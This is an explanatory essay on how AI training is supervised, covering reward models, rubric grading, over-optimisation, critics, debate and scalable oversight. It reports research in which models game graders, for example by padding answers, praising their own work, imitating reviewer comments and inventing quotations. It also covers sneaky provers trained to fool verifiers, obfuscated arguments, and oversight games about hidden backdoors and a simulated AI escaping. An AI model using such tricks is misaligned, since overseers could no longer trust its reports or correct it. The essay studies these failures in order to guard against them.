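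The written reasoning may also have little to do with the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested this by cutting a model's reasoning short to see whether its answer changed, and by asking another model to work out the answer from the reasoning alone. Rewarding correct answers did not ensure that the reasoning passed either test. This matters most when a model is better than its trainers, because they may then have only its reasoning to judge its answers by.

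Proof assistants close this gap, since an invalid step makes the whole proof fail. But they don't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 in the natural numbers gives 0, so a careless translation can turn a hard theorem into an easy or false one. Someone who understands the subject still has to read the statement, though not the proof.

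## Replacing the expert judge with a model

No program can check whether a diagnosis is sound, a contract protects the client or a story is worth reading. Experts can judge such work, but too slowly for reinforcement learning. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), professionals took over an hour on average to compare pieces of work from their own fields. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts during training. At an hour each, grading them would take one person about 2,700 years of full-time work. Developers therefore use a model to grade instead of experts.

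### Learning to score from comparisons

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used it to train models to summarise posts from the website Reddit:

1. People read a post and two summaries of it, and pick the better summary. The team collected about 65,000 such comparisons.
2. A reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each summary a score.
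3. Another model writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring summaries more likely.

For a post x, the reward model gives a summary y the score r(x, y). Its loss on each comparison is

−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, other)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If summary A scores 2 and summary B scores 1, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer A 73% of the time. The loss is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B, so training changes the scores most when the model gave the person's choice a low probability. Adding 10 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged, because they depend only on the differences.

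In the third step, the model's reward is

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where π is the probability that the model being trained gives to the summary, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, and β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty discourages the model from drifting towards text unlike anything the reward model learned from.

People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained on people's judgements, to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to copy human summaries, the figure was 43%. A model with 6.7 billion weights, trained the same way as the small one, still won about 65% of comparisons after the team corrected for its longer summaries. The human summaries came from the people who had written the posts, though, not from professional editors.

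A reward model also learns the standards of its judges. In an earlier project, the hired judges liked summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon's team therefore trained its judges closely, and they came to agree with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves.

### Principles, rubrics and models that grade themselves

A model can also make the comparisons. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, people write general principles and a model picks which of two answers fits them better. Its choices then train a reward model, just as human choices would. Cunningham cites a 2023 study of summaries in which this kind of AI feedback worked about as well as human feedback. Readers preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 79% of the time with AI feedback and 80% with human feedback.

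General principles give little guidance on a specific medical question, so many developers now use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer to one question. Either experts or a model can write them. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a test built from 5,000 medical conversations. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model receives a question and a reference answer and lists which points are essential, important or optional, along with common mistakes.

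A grading model then decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula:

reward = (weights of desired features present + weights of undesired features absent) / total weight

Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, 3 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and 2 for not recommending a drug dose. An answer that only tells the patient to call an ambulance earns (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7.

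The grader may itself have learned from other models. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has several leading models mark the same answers and trains a smaller grader to match their median verdict on each criterion. The median removes one model's odd verdict but not a mistake that most models make.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model that gave itself feedback on open-ended questions by voting over several of its own judgements. Voting over six judgements raised its average score on RewardBench, a standard test of judging, from 87.0 to 89.6. By *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company had dropped conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to check. Instead, the model being trained grades its own attempts against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its answers and its grading together. DeepSeek says that this takes only a minimal set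 of human annotations. Those annotations matter because a model that marks its own work may otherwise keep confirming its own mistakes.

### Recognising better work than one can produce

A model may be able to recognise good answers that it cannot reliably write, so grading its own work need not be circular. People often recognise good work that they could not produce, and many can pick out a word they saw earlier but could not recall unprompted. Researchers call the difference between the ability to produce good work and the ability to recognise it the generation-verification gap.

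Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, define it for a model that writes N answers and picks the one it thinks best:

gap = average quality of the model's pick − average quality of a single answer

Suppose a model writes a good story 20% of the time and, when comparing a good story with a bad one, picks the good one 80% of the time. If it writes two stories, both are good 4% of the time and exactly one is good 32% of the time, so its pick is good 0.04 + 0.32 × 0.8 = 29.6% of the time, which is 9.6 percentage points more often than a single story. Picking by coin toss would leave the rate at 20%, but any judgement better than chance would raise it and so provide a signal for training.

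Motwani's team measured the gap in short fiction, using GPT-5.2 to judge quality. Two small Qwen models chose stories better than their average. The gap grew with the number of stories and was larger for the model with 8 billion weights than for the one with 4 billion.

The team then trained the smaller model with a frozen copy of itself as the judge. The copy compared every pair of stories written for the same prompt, and each story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time. So the model became a better writer than its judge, although this does not show that it wrote better than people. The judge needed a rubric that listed what to look for.

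There is a similar gap between recognising a fact and producing it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, using only plain statements. The models learned to tell correct answers from wrong ones before they could produce them. When they later learned unrelated facts, they forgot how to produce the old answers sooner than how to recognise them.

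In GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, the size of the gap between checking an answer and giving one depended on how much had been written about the subject. The researchers asked about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. The models could neither give nor check answers on subjects with very little coverage, and could do both on subjects with plenty. A model should therefore gain most from checking its own facts on subjects between those extremes.

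A model can also give the right answer itself but fail to reject a wrong one. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version, the open models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A grader with this fault would pass a medical answer based on withdrawn guidance.

### How well graders agree with experts

Experts often disagree with one another, so researchers compare how much a grader agrees with experts to how much the experts agree among themselves. The table gives results from three sets of work.

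GDPval covers tasks from 44 occupations, and its grader is based on GPT-5. The safety figures come from *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026). *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026) reports the figures for MedHELM, a collection of medical tasks graded by a jury of models. The measures differ between rows, so only numbers within the same row are comparable.

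| Work graded | Grader with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tasks (GDPval), average agreement | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| Medical tasks (MedHELM), intraclass correlation | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Safety of answers to clinical cases, kappa | 0.311 | 0.306 |

The five-point gap on GDPval is larger than it looks, because two graders who tossed coins would agree half the time if there were no ties. The automated grader's agreement rate was 15.7 points above that baseline and the experts' was 20.8 points above it, so the grader achieved about three quarters of the experts' margin. OpenAI still recommends human experts for grading these tasks.

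In the medical rows, the graders score slightly higher than the experts, but partly because the experts agree with each other so little. Kappa is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The judge's kappa with the clinicians on which answer was safer was about 0.31, which means they often disagreed, and the clinicians often disagreed among themselves too. The same judge agreed with clinicians much more on overall preference, with a kappa of 0.583, but Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues tested this only on pairs where every clinician who reviewed the answers had preferred the same one.

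A grader can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, even if it knows nothing they don't. Suppose each expert answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. Two experts then agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A grader that reliably gives the majority view of a large group of these experts would almost always be right, so it would agree with each expert about 80% of the time.

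A grader can agree with experts as often as they agree with each other and still have a serious fault. If it always gets the same fifth of the questions wrong, it agrees with an expert who is right 80% of the time on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions, just as another such expert would. But a model trained against it can learn to produce the kind of answer the grader always misjudges.

A model judge can also agree well with experts on average and still miss errors. When Theimer-Lienhard's team used two model judges to check medical training data, the judges caught only three of six factual errors and one of four invented claims. The sample is small, but these are the errors a medical grader most needs to catch.

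### What gets through the filter

Even an accurate grader lets through many bad answers when most answers are bad. If a share g of answers are good, and the grader passes a share t of the good ones and a share f of the bad ones, then the share of passing answers that are good is

gt / (gt + (1 − g)f)

Suppose 20 of 100 answers are good, and the grader passes 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. It passes 18 good answers and 8 bad ones, so 69% of the answers it passes are good. If training teaches the model to produce whatever the grader passes, bad answers may start to pass more often. The table shows the result when half of the bad answers pass.

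| Good answers out of 100 | Bad answers that pass | Good answers among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 69% |
| 20 | 50% | 31% |
| 40 | 50% | 55% |
| 2 | 10% | 16% |

In the third row, the model has doubled its number of good answers, but the filtered set is worse than in the first row because the grader now passes bad answers more often. The last row shows why it is hard to use a grader to go beyond experts. Good answers to the hardest questions are rare, so even the original grader would pass about five bad answers for every good one.

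### Training too hard against a grader

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes over-optimisation as a stage at which raising the grader's score lowers true quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how it develops. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models, called proxies. They then optimised answers against a proxy and treated the large model's scores as the answers' true quality.

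As the proxy's score rose, the true score first rose and then fell. The team used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was to generate n answers and keep the one the proxy scored highest. The true score R followed these curves:

- Best of n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised answers and the model's original ones, so it measures how far optimisation has moved the answers. The constant α reflects the early gain and β the later harm. The researchers chose the first formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

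For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, keeping the best of about 150 answers gives d = 2 and a true score of 1, which is the peak. Keeping the best of 150,000 raises d to 3.3 but lowers the true score to 0.57, because the larger search is more likely to select an answer that the proxy overrates.

Larger proxies and more training comparisons led to better true scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it started out better, and its true score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point as a smaller model's. A penalty for drifting from the original model, like the one used in the summarisation work, acted like stopping early. It did not raise the true score at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

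Random mistakes alone should not make the true score fall. Suppose the grader's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 10 points above average is then, on average, 5 points better than a typical answer. Half the apparent gain is luck, but choosing higher-scoring answers still helps. The measured decline therefore needs another explanation, such as mistakes that become larger or more common among unusual answers.

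*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two kinds of mistake by writing a grader's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

A judge model might be biased towards long answers, flattery or claims of success. Because this bias is systematic, the model being trained can learn to raise its score by producing more of whatever the judge favours. Researchers call this reward hacking.

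Removing the separate reward model does not solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a model directly on people's choices, and found that Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fitted their results well. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

### How models exploit a rubric

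Mahmoud's team studied the same problem with rubrics. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models from different companies then checked the grading. The team counted the criteria that the grader had newly marked as satisfied but all three checkers rejected.

| Newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected | Medicine | Science |
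|---|---|---|
| Weak grader, early in training | 39% | 63% |
| Weak grader, late in training | 65% | 75% |
| Stronger grader, throughout | 15–21% | 19–28% |

With the weak grader, a growing share of the apparent progress was false. The medical model's score on HealthBench, which the team had not used for training, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger grader, the score was still rising when training ended.

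Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, though the weak one made about seven times as many. Often a criterion required two things, such as a drug and its dose, and the grader marked it as met when the answer gave only one. In other cases the grader credited a claim that the answer only implied, or accepted an answer that was on the right topic but didn't meet the criterion.

A better grader still applies the rubric it is given. When the three checkers used the rubric, they preferred the answers of the medical model trained with the stronger grader to the untrained model's on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

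The rubrics probably encouraged this, because 90.2% of their weight was for including something and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead. During training, answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. The evidence is a correlation, and the checkers were models that may miss the same errors, but all three showed the same direction for every change.

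Models can also learn to praise their own work. *OPD Before RL* (2026) examined responses that claimed to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. When a model regraded them under instructions not to reward such claims alone, their score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. At one stage of training, all eight responses in 41.2% of the groups earned full marks from the rubric, so the rubric scores provided no training signal in those groups, even if some responses were much better than others.

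Some biases, such as a preference for longer answers, appear even when nobody has trained a model against the grader. Theimer-Lienhard's team fine-tuned a medical model on example answers, and its HealthBench score rose from 39.4% to 49.3%. After the team adjusted for answer length, it rose from 35.7% to 40.3%, less than half as much.

### Graders that prefer their own style

A grader may also favour answers that resemble its own. The GPT-5-based grader in GDPval agreed less with experts when it assessed work by OpenAI's more capable models. Experts also agreed less with each other about better work, which is harder to judge, but this does not seem to fully explain the result, because the grader came closest to matching the experts' level of agreement on models from other companies. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that models often favour their own responses.

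The bias does not always appear in comparisons between model families. The MeditronFO tests compared a model built on the Swiss model Apertus with MedGemma, which is based on Google's Gemma. A Gemma judge gave the Apertus model a win rate of 41.4%, compared with 28.9% from a Qwen judge. The 12.5-point difference still shows how much a result can depend on the choice of judge. The main results use a majority vote of three judges.

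Self-preference should do less harm when a model compares only its own answers, as in the fiction experiment, because those answers all share its general style. It can still do some harm if the judge favours the most typical ones, since training would then strengthen the model's habits without improving its work.

### Keeping the grader ahead of the model

Developers can make a grader harder to exploit by changing its criteria during training. Motwani's team added a new criterion every 100 steps and gave the newest one half of the total weight. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the resulting model beat the original 73.9% of the time. A model trained with a fixed rubric won only 57.5% of the time, because its reward kept rising after its stories had stopped improving. The team also switched from absolute scores to comparisons, so the new criteria may not account for all of the improvement.

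*RubricArmor* (2026) reviews other remedies, including combining several reward models and leaving out a random part of the rubric at each step. Combining reward models helps only if they have different faults, and leaving out criteria cannot add one that the rubric lacks. The paper's own method repairs faulty rubrics before training.

Another option is to stop training when the model is at its best. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities moved closer together as the model absorbed the rubric. In all four main runs, they were closest within 100 training steps of the point where the three checkers rated the model highest. The weak grader's score could not serve as a warning, because it was still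 at or near its highest when training ended.

Developers can also go back to the experts. Stiennon's team designed its three steps to be repeated, so that people could compare the newest summaries and the reward model could learn from mistakes that were new to its training data. This corrects the reward model only while the experts can still tell which new answer is better.

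## Helping a judge assess work it could not produce

When work is too long or too difficult for experts to judge alone, they need help, usually from another model. Researchers call the problem of supervising such work scalable oversight. They try to replace a judgement the supervisor can't make with one it can, such as whether a particular line of code has the fault a critic describes.

### A critic points out the flaw

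McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to find mistakes in ChatGPT's code. To get code with known mistakes, they paid programmers to insert subtle bugs and describe them. The programmers then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the team used these rankings to train CriticGPT by reinforcement learning from human feedback.

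CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than programmers who reviewed the code without its help, even though the programmers typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. For mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

The critic also helped outside programming. The team ran it on ChatGPT answers, mostly without code, that one person had rated flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, a second person who read the critique gave the answer a much lower rating in 24% of cases. Without a critique, second raters did this for only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The comparison slightly overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, but it shows that reviewers should focus on those answers.

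The critic's main weakness is that it reports bugs that don't exist. Critiques that list more problems catch more real bugs but also contain more false claims. People who edited the critic's output removed some of the false claims and still caught about as many bugs. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether training on the improved ratings leads to better code. They also warn that a critic may add consistent biases of its own.

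OpenAI later built a reviewer that can read a whole code repository and run the code. By October 2025 it was checking more than 100,000 outside code changes a day, according to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. They want it to comment only when the expected benefit is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

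Suppose missing a real bug would waste an hour later, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment with a 50% chance of being correct saves 20 minutes on average, while one with a 10% chance wastes 8.

Programmers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. For changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding model, the figure was 46%. The coding model and the reviewer are the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. When the reviewer had little time to think, its ability to find known bugs dropped faster on model-written code than on human-written code. That test used only bugs people had already confirmed, so it can't measure how many bugs everyone missed.

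### Splitting a question into parts

A critique is little use to a person who can't tell whether it is right. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification, which builds up to hard questions from easier ones. In what *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) considers the most straightforward version, a person answers questions with a model's help. A new model learns to imitate the person and the helper together, and then becomes the next helper.

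Suppose a person can add only two numbers at a time, and a first model has learned to do the same. To add four numbers, the person asks the model for the sum of each pair and adds the two results. A second model learns to give the sum of four numbers directly. With this model's help, the person can add eight. After nine rounds, the latest model can add 1,024 numbers, although the person has never added more than two at a time. Beth Barnes, who has worked on these methods, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that the final model in effect imitates a tree of helpers.

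Christiano and colleagues note that their method resembles AlphaGo Zero's expert iteration but has no external reward, such as the result of a game, to expose mistakes, so a mistake in one part passes into everything built on it. For example, adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions. If each addition has a 1% chance of a new mistake, and any mistake spoils the total, the answer will be right about once in 29,000 attempts. If the chance is one in 100,000, the answer will be right 99% of the time. Voting over repeated answers can reduce the error rate if the mistakes are random.

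The 2018 experiments used algorithmic tasks, which split into clear parts. They showed that a model can learn complex behaviour this way, but they didn't show that people can split up a legal dispute or a research plan.

### Two models argue before a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two models argue against each other while a person judges which gave the more truthful and useful information. The judge then has to examine only the points on which the models disagree.

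A judge who can add only two numbers at a time can use a debate to check the total of the earlier column of 1,024 numbers. One debater states a total, and the other disputes it. The first must then give a total for each half of the column, and the judge checks that the two add up to the original claim. The second debater picks the half it thinks is wrong, and the first splits that half in the same way. By the tenth addition, the dispute is about two numbers on the page. If the original total was wrong, the second debater can always win by picking a half with a wrong total each time, but if it was right, there is no error to find.

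Irving and colleagues made a more general argument using complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources they require. A judge working alone can settle problems in a class called NP, whose answers come with a short proof that the judge can check, such as a completed sudoku. If both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class most researchers believe is much larger. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length. A written proof might have to cover every possible reply, but two perfect debaters can play the game, and the judge only has to see who wins.

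Debate can also save the judge a lot of work. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that for any problem debate can settle, the number of points the judge must inspect grows no faster than the logarithm of the problem's size. In the addition example, doubling the column's length adds one check.

In the first experiment, two programs competed to convince an image classifier that could see only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

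### Debate with human and model judges

Language models are imperfect debaters, and results with them have varied. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. Debate tends to do better when the debaters can read a text that the judge can't, partly because they can quote evidence from it. When the judge can see everything, it often does about as well answering the question alone as it does with a debate.

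In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without a hidden text. Across five experiments, 507 people judged pairs of statements about little-known developments in science and technology. About half started with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements, taking three turns each, with up to 100 words per turn.

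Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Random guessing would have scored 50%, so a label from one judge would be a poor training signal even after debate. Panels that weighted their members' votes did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Model judges improved less reliably. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. When copies of similar judges discussed a case, a judge that alone had the right answer abandoned it more often than a judge that alone had the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed in more diverse panels.

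*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a possible explanation for such mixed results. In its experiments, one copy of a strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and another copy acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score compared with consultancy. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones.

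| Debaters | Judge | Problems debater solves alone | Problems judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The last two differences could be due to chance. The third and fourth pairs have almost the same gap in problem-solving ability, yet only one benefited. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic said. Five pairs are too few to establish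 a rule, but developers could check both conditions before relying on debate.

On these tasks, most of the benefit came from the critic's independent opening statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

### Training models to win debates

A debater that learns to win may learn to persuade the judge of false answers, but some evidence points the other way. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges became 4 percentage points more accurate after the debaters trained against each other. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) selected debating strategies only for how often they won, and judge accuracy rose with the debaters' ratings. That paper calls this relatively weak evidence that the best possible debaters would bring out the truth.

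*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested the worry with much more training. A Gemini model learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems, and a smaller Gemini model judged whether its answers were correct. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. In the debate version, the larger model also learned to act as a critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver and critic were each rewarded with the share of votes they received.

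| Training signal | Highest accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The solver outperformed its judge even without a critic. Adding the critic closed about 45% of the remaining gap to training on correct answers, a gain of only two points. The larger benefit was keeping accuracy near its peak. With the judge alone, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The solver learned to add comments that imitated the judge or another reviewer, and 30% of the way through training these appeared in about 90% of its solutions. Developers without an answer key would not know when to stop such a run.

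Persuasion remained a problem in debate. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also leaves less room to explain a subtle error. When they made the judge much weaker, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply partly made up for the weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues think models will exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debate.

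They also trained critics using correct answers. The critics quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but were slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth, so a judge may still reject a correct critique.

### Solutions written for a checker

A model can also learn to write solutions that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small verifier to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that fooled it. The verifier became harder to fool over repeated rounds of training.

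The effect carried over to people with limited time. As training went on, they became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's. The method can therefore produce clearer explanations, but also more convincing mistakes if training rewards them.

Training one model to be both correct and easy to check can make it less accurate, an effect called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves the model that solves the problems unchanged and trains a second model to translate its solutions into a form that is easier to check. This avoided the loss of accuracy, but the team has not yet measured how much it helps human readers.

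Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, applied similar ideas to proofs in ordinary mathematical language, which a proof assistant can't check directly. They trained the system in stages:

1. Experts scored model-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). A verifier learned to list a proof's flaws and predict its score.
2. The verifier could predict the right score while inventing the flaws. The team therefore trained a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported flaws are real, and used its ratings to improve the verifier. The average quality of the reports, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.
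3. A prover learned to write proofs and assess them. The proof's score made up 76% of its reward, and the accuracy of its self-assessment made up 24%.

A fatally flawed proof earns nothing if the prover calls it perfect, but up to 0.24 if the prover correctly explains what is wrong. A complete proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

In the last two rounds, models also replaced the experts who labelled new proofs. The verifier examined each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked any flaws it reported. A proof counted as correct if no reported flaw held up. If each examination has a 10% chance of catching a subtle flaw, 64 independent examinations will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if the verifier can't recognise that kind of flaw, repeating the examination doesn't help, and the faulty proof enters the training data as correct. Shao and colleagues report that in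 their quality checks, the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

The finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition where the best human score was 90. It also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with 64 proofs per problem and refined them for up to 16 rounds, which took far more computation than a single attempt. Human experts graded the final proofs, so the scores are reliable, but the results don't show how well the verifier would work on proofs that experts can't assess.

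### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how quickly oversight fails as the overseen model becomes more capable than its overseer. They had language models play four games and gave each model separate Elo ratings as overseer and as opponent. The overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

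The team then fitted lines relating these ratings to each model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. As general ability rose, opponents in the backdoor game improved faster than overseers. In debate, judges improved while debaters stayed about the same.

The table gives the estimated chance of success when the opponent's general rating is 400 points higher.

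| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Vote out a hidden killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a deliberately hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks best only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. At this gap, the judge does barely better than guessing.

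These estimates already allow for intermediate overseers, where each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. Suppose an overseer leads an equally capable opponent by 400 points in some game, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to a player's score in either role. Against an opponent 800 points more capable, the overseer is 400 points behind and wins 9% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each overseer leads by 200 and wins 76% of the time, so all four succeed 33% of the time. Eight steps of 100 points lower the chance to 27%, because there are more opportunities to fail. When the game favours the opponent, a single step may be best.

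The percentages depend on simple games and on linear trends that may not hold for stronger models. The opponents also deceived the overseer because they were instructed to, and a model that had learned to deceive might behave differently.

### Errors that neither side can find

Debate about the column of numbers works because the second debater can add up each half and find the wrong one. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes debates between people on physics questions where this approach failed. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument whose conclusion both sides knew was false, but neither could find the faulty step. The paper calls this an obfuscated argument.

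They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that it has no prime factors smaller than some number X, and none larger. At least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could always tell which one was false could use that ability to find the factors, and RSA encryption relies on the factors being too hard to find. The honest debater can only reply that the argument must contain a mistake somewhere. The dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the quick test works.

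Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, but they found the physics arguments much harder to tell from honest ones. Spot checks are little help. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, checking 20 steps at random will find it 2% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it takes 950 checks. Barnes and Christiano had no fix for obfuscated arguments, though they had fixed other tricks. For instance, to stop a debater from changing what it meant by a vague statement, they let its opponent question a saved copy of the debater that did not know how the debate had continued.

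The problem affects decomposition too. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a model's reasoning may be short even when the version a person could check is too long to write out. Someone then has to choose which parts to check, and perhaps neither debater knows where the error is.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial answer. One debater splits the problem into parts, and the other estimates the probability that each part is right instead of having to find the wrong one. If neither debater can tell which one of 100 parts is wrong, the second can give each a probability of 99%. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the first debater then gains very little by hiding the error. But arguments with many essential steps remain difficult. If each of 1,000 independent steps is 99.9% likely to be right, the whole argument has only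 a 37% chance of being right. Trained models may also debate less well than the proof requires.

Some knowledge comes from experience rather than a chain of steps. After seeing thousands of patients, a doctor may be 90% sure of a diagnosis but unable to give a layperson an argument that justifies that confidence. Barnes and Christiano expect many important decisions to depend on knowledge like this, and suggest looking for ways to trust what a model has learned from data. One way is to count how many of the model's earlier diagnoses proved correct. A supervisor can do this without being able to follow the diagnoses, if the patients' later health or further tests settled the question.

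## Models that train their successors, round after round

If a model can supply the supervision for its successor, the successor can do the same for the model after it. This loop could produce models far more capable than the original trainers, or it could stall after a few rounds. The outcome depends on how the gain changes from round to round.

Suppose the first round raises a model's score by 10 points, on a scale with no maximum, and each later round gains r times as much as the one before. If r is less than 1, the total approaches

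10 / (1 − r)

If each round gains half as much as the last (r = 0.5), the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total approaches 20. If each round gains at least as much as the last, the total has no limit in this simple model.

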